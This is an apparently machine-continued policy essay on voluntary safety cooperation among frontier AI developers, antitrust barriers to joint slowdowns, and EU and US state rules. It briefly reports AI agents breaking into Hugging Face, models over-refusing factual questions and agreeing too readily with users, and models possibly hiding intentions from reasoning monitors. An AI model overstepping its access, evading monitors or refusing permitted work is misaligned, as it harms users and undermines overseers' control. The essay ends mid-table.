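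xAI is the most obvious absentee. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires a company to acknowledge the risks of frontier models in public, disclose how it evaluates and reduces them, and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The bar for capability is lower, since a company qualifies with a model that beats everything in wide use for a year or more. xAI could probably have met that, but it did not finish its safety framework until the second half of 2025, and it may never have applied. A club that admits only companies with a safety record has little hold over the ones that worry its members most.

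The Forum is also small and is funded by member fees. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* puts its revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six companies split the larger sum equally, each paid $500,000. Even the federal testing institute has much more money. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, each member has one seat on the board, and the Forum does not lobby.

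The Forum's work did not slow down after the reversal. It published eight issue briefs in the 18 months between its launch and Trump's inauguration, and ten more in the next 18 months, along with five longer technical reports and a research update on nuclear security. New organizations usually start slowly, so the increase means less than it seems to.

Developers continued to cooperate on much the same subjects: biology, cyberattacks, the security of the models themselves, and the companies' safety frameworks. The official program of the Paris summit included little on those frameworks, so the Forum held its own event during the summit on how to make them compatible. In May 2025, it described an emerging consensus among developers on a core biosafety threshold, the level of biological skill at which a model may need further tests or stronger safeguards.

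In late 2023, the Forum's founders and several philanthropies had also set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund to support research. Its first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients. One of the fund's grantees built a test of 322 questions on troubleshooting virus research, which both developers and regulators can use. The Forum took over the fund in 2025 after the institute that ran it decided to close, and that November it awarded another $5.2 million to 11 recipients. The donors had probably promised most of the money before the reversal.

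### The agreement of March 2025

On 28 March 2025, two months after Trump revoked Biden's order, the Forum announced that all six members had signed an agreement to exchange information about risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* names three categories:

- *vulnerabilities*, meaning flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards, for example with a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks the model into ignoring its rules) or with poisoned training data;
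- *threats*, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work;
- *capabilities of concern*, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks or "model autonomy".

The companies had agreed to tell each other about the danger of AI autonomy, but four months later the Action Plan left it out of its recommendations for testing frontier models.

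Only members receive the information, and they may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, evaluating safety, planning for incidents and fixing a company's own security. The restriction matters because information about what a rival's model can do, or where it fails, would also interest product designers. It would be hard to enforce, however, because members may use shared material to generate training data that closes a known safety gap, and an outsider could hardly distinguish this from ordinary work on the model.

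Members are not obliged to share any particular finding. The Forum distinguishes its agreement from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority about a defined kind of event, usually because the law requires it. It told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory reporting (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). It argues that companies will tell their peers less if a warning can trigger a duty to tell a regulator. The argument is plausible, but it also suits companies that would rather not report. If the Forum is right, the end of the federal reporting duty may have made the agreement slightly easier to sign.

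Work on the March 2025 agreement began around the spring of 2024, before the reversal, so the agreement was not a response to it. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. Its mandate to share information dates from its launch in 2023, and the agreement completed work that the companies had promised President Biden.

The six developers could have let the sharing agreement drop. Unlike the safety frameworks of February 2025, it had no public deadline, and a member that stalled would have attracted little attention. All six signed anyway. They may have done so partly out of habit and because they had already paid a year of legal bills, but a company that had taken part only to please Biden's officials could easily have backed out. The agreement is therefore better evidence than the frameworks that developers had their own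 reasons to cooperate.

### What outsiders cannot check

On 16 February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had "successfully shared" the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or software that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. The Forum said the exchange had helped members make their models safer and more secure.

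The update does not include the number of warnings or an example of a flaw that one company found and another fixed. OpenAI's account of its work with the federal testing institute was far more specific. The Forum has good reason to keep the details of a working jailbreak secret, but publishing the number of warnings would not help an attacker.

Without such a count, outsiders cannot tell whether all six members contribute or whether one or two supply most of the material while the others read it. This is the free-rider problem again, and only the members could notice it. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear", and the February update did little to clarify them.

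The Forum also planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and was still working on this in May 2026. Until it succeeds, a jailbreak that works on every company's models might prompt a warning to OpenAI and Meta through this channel but not to xAI.

The companies' arrangement was running before the government had set a start date for its own. In February 2026, an official at the federal cybersecurity agency said there was no timeline for creating the information-sharing center that the Action Plan had proposed, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

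A private channel puts everyone outside it at a disadvantage. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in the spring of 2026, but Meserole told Congress that June that it fit a trend that had been visible for nearly two years. He said that policymakers' awareness of the trend had been "relatively low". He recommended strengthening the existing channels and giving companies clearer guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export control law. But the Forum exists partly to inform governments, and its members had presumably been following the same trend, so they may have warned one another better than they warned anyone else.

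### A common interest in stopping copies

The best-known use of the Forum is partly commercial. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three rivals were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than building the same abilities from scratch. It is adversarial when done on a large scale and in violation of the stronger model's terms of service.

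OpenAI and Microsoft accused DeepSeek of copying soon after it released R1 in January 2025. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of the same thing in February 2026, and the Forum published a brief on the subject that month.

There is a safety argument for stopping these copies. Meserole points out that distillation passes on a model's abilities but not its safeguards, so criminals can use an openly released copy without safeguards stopping them. But developers would want to stop even harmless copies for commercial reasons. FDD notes that many of the leading Chinese models are cheaper than their American competitors, or free.

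Cooperation worked here because a copier that OpenAI catches may try Anthropic or Google next, so each company benefits from the others' warnings and gives up little by helping them. In the earlier example of four developers deciding whether to sign a pledge, this would be a pledge that gives each developer more than it gives up by signing. The companies also did not risk a conflict with the White House, which shared their concern about China. The episode shows that fierce competitors can run a joint defense without government officials taking part, provided the danger comes from somebody else. It is weak evidence that they would cooperate against dangers from their own products.

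### Researchers speak for themselves

In July 2025, about forty researchers, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper on a safety method that rival laboratories could easily lose. Many recent models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and a person or another program can read this text for signs that the model intends to cheat or cause harm. The paper argues that models need the text as a kind of working memory on hard tasks, so some of their plans tend to show up in it. The check is imperfect because a model may leave things out.

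The ability to monitor a model by reading its reasoning is also fragile. Rewarding a model only for results may cause its reasoning to drift away from readable language, and punishing suspicious reasoning may teach the model to hide it. Future models might not reason in words at all. The researchers asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

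That request came closer to joint restraint than anything the Forum had published. A model that reasons without words might be faster or cheaper, and a company that refused to use one could fall behind a rival that did. But the people who signed were researchers, and none of their employers promised to give up such a design. A government was also partly involved, because one of the two lead authors, Tomek Korbak, worked at the UK AI Security Institute. The other, Mikita Balesni, worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. People outside the large laboratories therefore helped bring them together.

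Six months later, on 27 January 2026, the Forum published a non-binding issue brief, also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. This moved the topic from a group of individuals to a body that the companies run.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already on the market, so neither company had to reveal an unreleased product. However, each relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published their findings on 27 August.

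Neither company's models did clearly better overall. Anthropic found that o3 generally behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as planning an attack. Most of the models from both companies were too ready to agree with the user. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. The Claude models were good at putting their developer's instructions above a user's, but did less well against some jailbreaks.

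Such results are hard to compare, because each company knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them. The exercise is more informative about how the companies cooperated. Without any official arranging it, each let its closest competitor look for embarrassing behavior in its models and publish the findings. At the start of August, after the tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety evaluations, Wired reported. The companies still published their results afterward.

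The exercise does not seem to have become routine. Both companies called it a pilot, but neither appears to have published a second round, and the Forum's publications up to July 2026 include no similar exercise among its six members. One round may have been enough for the two companies because, in 2025, government testers in Washington and London could already examine their models before release, with less risk of giving a rival an advantage. Or the exercise may have depended on a few enthusiastic researchers who then turned to other work.

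### Plans for a standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organization, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September.

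Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned AI safety group on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by early 2027.

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the three companies had originally wanted federal oversight, until a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese-language summary of the same reporting, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the federal plan. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves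 before the government got further involved.

The planned authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, guidance that nobody had provided since 2023. Its founders had not decided whether it should run tests itself or leave them to the federal institute.

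FINRA is effective largely because the government backs it. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it by law, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies' version would have none of this at first, and Stan found no account of its enforcement powers. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but it is fair to ask who would write the tests that smaller competitors must pass.

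One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another such organization would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding an institution. The Forum already had a mandate to identify best practices. The companies' willingness to plan a second body suggests they thought the Forum was too weak, or at least not built to test models or certify auditors.

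### What rivals worked on together

| Subject | Joint work after January 2025 | What it asked of a company |
|---|---|---|
| Security and copying | Sharing agreement; detection of distillation | Pass on warnings, and receive others in return |
| Biology | Shared threshold for concern; research grants | Compare methods, then choose its own safeguards |
| Cyberattacks | Sharing agreement; technical report of February 2026 | Pass on warnings and compare methods |
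| Measurement | Reports on evaluation; the OpenAI and Anthropic tests | Let others see some of its models' faults |
| Readable reasoning | Position paper; Forum brief | Perhaps forgo a training method, though no company promised to |
| Limits on release or development | None made public | Wait while rivals might go ahead |

In the first four rows, a company gets something useful in return and can keep releasing models at its own pace. Companies stayed interested in these subjects and kept cooperating on them without a federal convener. The subjects also matched the administration's concerns about weapons, hackers and China, so these cases can't show what would have happened if Washington had actively discouraged the work.

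Developers had agreed to no joint limits on release or development under Biden, so the reversal had none to end. They still agreed to none after January 2025, even though they had a shared forum, a legal framework for exchanging secrets and a common view of the biological danger. Antitrust law made joint limits riskier than other forms of cooperation, but the potential loss of business is enough to explain their absence. A developer can warn rivals about a jailbreak in an afternoon, whereas delaying a release can lose it customers permanently.

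Forum members came close to a joint limit on biosafety. They broadly agreed on the threshold at which a model becomes worrying, but a joint limit would also need an agreement on what every member does when a model reaches it. The Forum asks only that each member have safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release, and each member decides for itself when to delay or suspend a release.

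## Antitrust law and the legal risk of cooperating

The Frontier Model Forum's six members needed about a year, and a lot of their lawyers' time, to agree on how to warn one another about weaknesses and threats. A joint promise to delay model releases would be much harder to defend in court, because customers would wait longer for products than they would under competition.

### What the law forbids

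The Sherman Act of 1890 bans separate companies from making agreements that restrain trade. This ban doesn't apply to a company acting alone, although the act separately forbids a single company from monopolizing a market. Anthropic can generally decide by itself to hold back a model for a year, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with OpenAI that both will do so.

Courts condemn some agreements without weighing their effects, because agreements of that type almost always hurt customers. Examples are agreements between rivals to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, asking whether the agreement harms competition, whether it also benefits competition, and whether a milder restriction would have brought the same benefits.

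Safety is a weak defense under either approach. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978, holding that courts may consider an agreement's effect on competition but may not accept the argument that competition itself is bad for the public. A developer that says racing makes AI dangerous is making nearly the same argument as the engineers.

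The Justice Department can prosecute clear cartels as crimes, and both it and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue to stop other illegal agreements. Customers can also sue for three times their losses.

### Three hypothetical agreements

Suppose four leading developers agree to warn each other about prompts that defeat the safeguards on all their models, and one of them finds such a prompt. Each company fixes its own product and still sets its own prices, features and release dates. Customers get safer products and lose nothing, so the legal risk is low. The risk rises if the warnings include other information, such as when a developer will launch its next model or how good that model is, because rivals then know how hard they have to compete.

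Suppose the four agree to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, using the same test before every release, and to publish the results. If each company then decides for itself whether to release the model, a court would probably treat the test as an ordinary industry standard and weigh its effects on competition. The legal risk is greater if the companies promise to hold back any model that fails, or if the test is too expensive for smaller competitors. Industries have abused safety standards before. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a standards body's meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic pipe out of the electrical code. They said plastic was a fire hazard, but the Supreme Court refused to give them immunity from an antitrust suit.

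Finally, suppose the four agree that none of them will release a new model until 90 days after finishing it. This agreement directly limits what customers can buy and when, so a court might condemn it without weighing its effects. The developers would reply that the court should weigh them, because judges have little experience of such delays. But the developers would then need to show a benefit to competition, while their real reason is public safety. They could argue that people buy more AI when they trust it, though this seems a weak justification for withholding every new model for three months.

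An antitrust case against American carmakers is a partial precedent. The carmakers had presented their cooperation on exhaust fumes as a joint effort against smog, but the Justice Department accused them of using it to delay pollution controls. They settled in 1969. The carmakers were allegedly delaying a safety improvement, whereas AI developers would be delaying the dangerous product itself. That difference matters morally, but the 1978 ruling makes it hard to use in court.

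If Congress imposed the same 90-day delay, the companies would be obeying a law and would not need to agree with each other. The waiting period that Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026 would avoid the antitrust problem this way.

### What a government can offer

Officials can reduce the risk in several ways, but most of these leave customers free to sue.

| Form of help | What it does | Does it protect against customers' suits? |
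|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Tells all companies how officials judge common types of agreement | No |
| Review letter | Tells particular companies whether officials intend to challenge their plan | No |
| Statutory exemption | Makes the conduct it covers lawful | Yes |
| Formal role in the talks | Under the Defense Production Act, officials can sponsor and supervise an agreement among rivals | Yes, if the companies keep to the approved agreement |

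The last of these requires the attorney general to find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose, and it requires officials to supervise the meetings, so a White House invitation alone is not enough. Nothing suggests that Biden's staff used this procedure for the White House commitments, which had little need for it because they included no joint restraint.

Informal government encouragement gives companies almost no protection under antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices, and said it would not have mattered if federal employees had known of the scheme and tacitly approved. This is a problem for the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. The White House reportedly told the three to agree on standards among themselves, but that instruction would not excuse a standard that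 illegally kept competitors out.

Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Companies that don't want to hear a rival's proposal can still cite legal risk as a reason not to.

### The missing guidelines

From April 2000, companies could consult federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Foley & Lardner's *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2025) explains that the topics covered included joint research, information sharing and some trade association activities. The guidelines also described "safety zones", types of collaboration that officials would not normally challenge.

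The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, forty days before Trump took office. The Justice Department said the guidelines relied on outdated methods, failed to address new technologies such as AI, and risked creating safe harbors with no basis in law. It advised companies to read the statutes and court decisions instead. The FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 for the withdrawal, with Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting.

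The loss of the antitrust safety zones probably affected frontier developers less than many other companies. One zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, and the leading developers would almost certainly have exceeded that limit. The zones also excluded agreements that courts condemn outright, so they would have offered little reassurance to companies planning a joint delay.

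When officials withdrew the guidelines, they said they stood by the guidance most useful to the developers, a separate policy that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns". One reason they gave was that such information is very technical. A warning about hackers trying to steal model weights fits this description well, and a working jailbreak fits it fairly well. A finding that a new model can help design a pathogen does not obviously fit, because it describes what a product can do, and plans to delay a release are not threat information.

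Companies were unsure how far antitrust law let them cooperate, even on security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not know how much they could lawfully share under the existing guidance in their joint effort to detect copying of their models, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics. They indicated that they would cooperate more if the guidance were clearer. Anthropic made a similar statement, quoted in Lawfare, that clarity would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from joint work even when it is clearly beneficial.

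In February 2026, the Trump administration began work on replacement guidelines. Ferguson, by then chairman of the FTC, said the previous administration had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment" and had left millions of businesses without guidance. The Justice Department asked for comments by 24 April and listed information and data sharing among the possible subjects. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the update as still in progress, and in November antitrust experts were still calling for guidance on AI safety.

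### The proposed information-sharing center

The Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to spread information about AI security threats. Banks, electric utilities and other industries have used similar centers for years. The center was meant for operators of critical infrastructure, but it could also have given developers an official channel for some of their warnings, such as a report of an attack that endangered a rival's customers as well as their own.

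The center still had no timeline in February 2026 and does not appear to have opened since. However, Gold Eagle, the White House's clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, does some of the work the center was meant to do.

The developers probably lost little legal protection because of the delay. The center would have handled security threats, where the antitrust risk was already lowest, and the Action Plan did not propose an antitrust exemption for it. Smaller developers had more to lose because they could not use the Forum's private channel.

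### The request for a waiver

Amodei raised the legal problem when he called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. He said it would help if the government mediated talks between developers "or at least" enabled them, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Officials would not have to take part, he said, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

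Sam Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The two positions are compatible if Altman meant shared tests and standards and Amodei meant talks about slowing down. In the three examples above, Altman would be right that there is no need to wait in the case of the vulnerability, and mostly right in the case of the test, but Amodei would have good reason to want legal protection before discussing the delay.

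A waiver from the Justice Department and the FTC would have protected developers only from those agencies. To stop customers from suing, Amodei needed either legislation from Congress or a formally supervised agreement.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill earlier that year. The exemption had evidently not become law by September, since the companies were still asking for one. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

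Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules while also seeking permission to agree on limits. Another senior American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

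In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This went well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations that Amodei had described. The administration accused the companies of "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) also called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they thought safety talks could go ahead with the right structure.

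The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown would benefit the leading companies if it also restricted the ones behind them. But Ferguson was not necessarily right to see a contradiction, because a developer that fears a race might sensibly want a law and, until one passes, permission to talk to its rivals.

### The subscribers' suit

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Huamani, they allege that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals. They say this would reduce what subscribers get for their money. They also cite the employees' July open letter as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

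The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to a "shortcut" in which the companies replace individual accountability with collective restraint.

These concessions leave the subscribers with a narrow case. Supreme Court decisions since the 1960s have generally protected competitors that lobby the government together, and both Amodei's essay and the July letter asked for government action. The subscribers therefore have to show that the four leaders also made promises to one another. Four people endorsing an idea on the same day is weak evidence of that, since none of them named a date or a model to hold back. Altman's comment about not waiting may help the subscribers most, but he was talking about giving confidence in safety and could have meant tests. The subscribers also have to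 show harm, but little visible slowing followed.

The court does not appear to have ruled on any part of the case by early December. Even if the subscribers lose, the suit may make executives more careful about answering a rival's proposal in public. It also shows that a promise from officials not to sue would have given developers little protection, since private parties could still sue.

### What antitrust experts advised

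In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities needed special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) prints seven answers without naming the experts. Only one expert would accept a formal exemption, as an alternative to guidance. Four others wanted or welcomed guidance without an exemption, and two of them suggested a review letter. The remaining two thought existing law was enough, though one of them wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that developers had shown they could not be trusted to contain the risks.

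One opponent of an exemption cited the long history of industries that set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Others doubted that Congress would write a sensible exemption, or feared that the technology would make it obsolete, which is less of a risk with guidance because guidance is easier to change.

The experts disagreed more seriously about how much cooperation the rule of reason allows. One thought it could handle legitimate cooperation. Another argued that the engineers' case may rule out trading less competition for more safety, and that the antitrust agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to make such trades. The disagreement hardly matters for shared warnings, because better security also makes a better product, but it could determine whether a joint delay is lawful. If the second expert is right, guidance could clarify the limit for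 companies but could not make the delay lawful.

### An obstacle older than the reversal

The legal obstacle predated the 2025 reversal. The Sherman Act is more than a century old, Biden promised in his AI order to stop unlawful collusion, and his officials withdrew the collaboration guidelines. Trump's administration was trying to give companies clearer guidance than it had inherited.

The reversal may also have made legal protection for cooperation less likely. An administration that took the danger seriously could have sponsored a supervised agreement or asked Congress for an antitrust exemption. Trump's officials dismissed the request in 2026. But Biden's officials had done neither when they had the chance, so developers lost at most the possibility of such protection.

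The withdrawal of the guidelines did not stop the cooperation that companies most wanted. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, less than four months after the withdrawal, and later used the Forum to counter copying despite their doubts about the law. Antitrust law does pose a real barrier to a joint delay, but an exemption would not remove companies' fear of losing customers.

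## The European Union, the states and Britain as alternative conveners

Frontier developers would not need antitrust protection for precautions that a law required them all to take, but Congress passed no such law after the 2025 reversal. The European Union already had one, and California, New York and Illinois passed their own. Britain still had no such law and relied on its testing institute.

### A code that companies helped to write

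The EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS that compares frontier AI rules, notes that the Act words these duties broadly and leaves the details to a code of practice. The European Commission published that code on 10 July 2025.

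The Commission had begun the work in September 2024, before Trump's election, so it was not stepping in for the US government. Its AI Office brought together nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. Independent experts wrote the text. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. The experts published three drafts, took comments on each, and met developers in separate workshops. Rival companies worked on the same text to the same timetable, as they had with the White House commitments.

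The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is meant for the most powerful models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A company that signs it promises to:

- write a safety framework, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office;
- assess each model for at least four dangers, namely weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation;
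- decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if the model stays within that limit;
- send the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market;
- have outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators;
- report serious incidents, within two days if they disrupt critical infrastructure and within 15 days for less urgent harms.

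Companies had already promised much of this in Seoul. The code's main addition is that the AI Office reads the frameworks and asks questions about them, a job no official had after Seoul. But the code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks. A rival may therefore learn less from what a company publishes under the code than from a framework on that company's website.

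### Who signed, and why Meta refused

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. Signers can use the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to show it some other way. The Commission has warned that it may ask companies that don't sign for more information. This largely removes the free-rider problem, because the Act applies to a company whether or not its rivals sign the code.

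Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI less than six months after Vance's speech in Paris. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

Meta had a point about outside evaluation, at least, since CSIS confirms that the code requires it, with exceptions, and the Act does not. Bengio answered that companies should not "grade their own homework". By refusing, Meta avoided having to promise to use outside evaluators, but it did not avoid the four duties.

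xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. As in Seoul, it accepted promises about severe risks at the request of a foreign authority.

The Act's duties for these developers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. By December 2026, penalties had therefore backed the code for only four months. Companies had evidently started to use it before fines were possible. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that sorts risks into four categories. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) lists these categories, which are the same four dangers that the code names. California law also required OpenAI to publish a framework, so the company apparently wrote one document for both governments.

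### California turns promises into duties

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill, in September 2024. It would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It took effect in January 2026.

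*SB 53* (2025), the legislature's summary by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, lists what large frontier developers must do. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report on each new model before releasing it. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent. They may not punish employees who report serious dangers to the authorities.

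SB 53's duty to publish a framework comes from the Seoul commitments, and its duty to report on new models resembles a White House commitment. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that the rules were "in line with voluntary commitments that companies have already made". The summaries on internal use are closer to the reporting duty that Trump ended, because officials can learn from them about a model the public has not seen. The bill also uses Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which CSIS describes as the reference point for most state bills.

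The penalties are small. A company that breaks the law, including by not following its own framework, can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the vetoed bill would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

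Anthropic supported SB 53. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 proposing instead that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature accepted only a limited version, for incident reports that meet a federal standard. The Senate's lists of supporters and opponents include no frontier developer. The listed opponents include eight business groups, among them TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which have large technology companies as members. A company could therefore oppose the bill through its trade association without being named.

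Another industry group, the Chamber of Progress, argued that the bill defined catastrophic risk too vaguely and would make developers write plans for far-fetched misuse. It also criticized a threshold based on computing costs, which the final version omitted.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the lobbying had weakened the law. For example, according to CSIS, legislators added a requirement in July 2025 that developers hire an outside evaluator, then removed it. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used one.

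### The first dispute over compliance

In September 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signers, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI had promised in its May framework to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of the four categories. Forlini reports that it then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

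OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. But the Midas Project replied that the older framework does not assess loss of control, which had become the most pressing danger after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In its answer, OpenAI did not explain the missing tiers. If the accusation is right, the maximum fine for three violations would be $3 million, a trivial amount for OpenAI.

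The dispute still shows the effect of California turning a promise into a legal duty. Critics could cite a law and a penalty in September 2026, whereas they could only complain that OpenAI had broken its word when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025.

But the law lets each company decide how much to promise. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune, "It's totally up to ..." Anthropic dropped most of its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic did not cite the law as a reason, but the law had made an ambitious promise more expensive to break.

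### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment explained that this version would have gone further than California's law by barring the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December only after agreeing amendments with the legislature. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) shows how closely the amendments follow California's text. According to CSIS, New York also dropped mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protections.

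OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the amended state law, which was mild, while asking for a federal one. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president had contributed to Leading the Future, a campaign fund that had targeted the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, in his run for Congress.

| | EU code and AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
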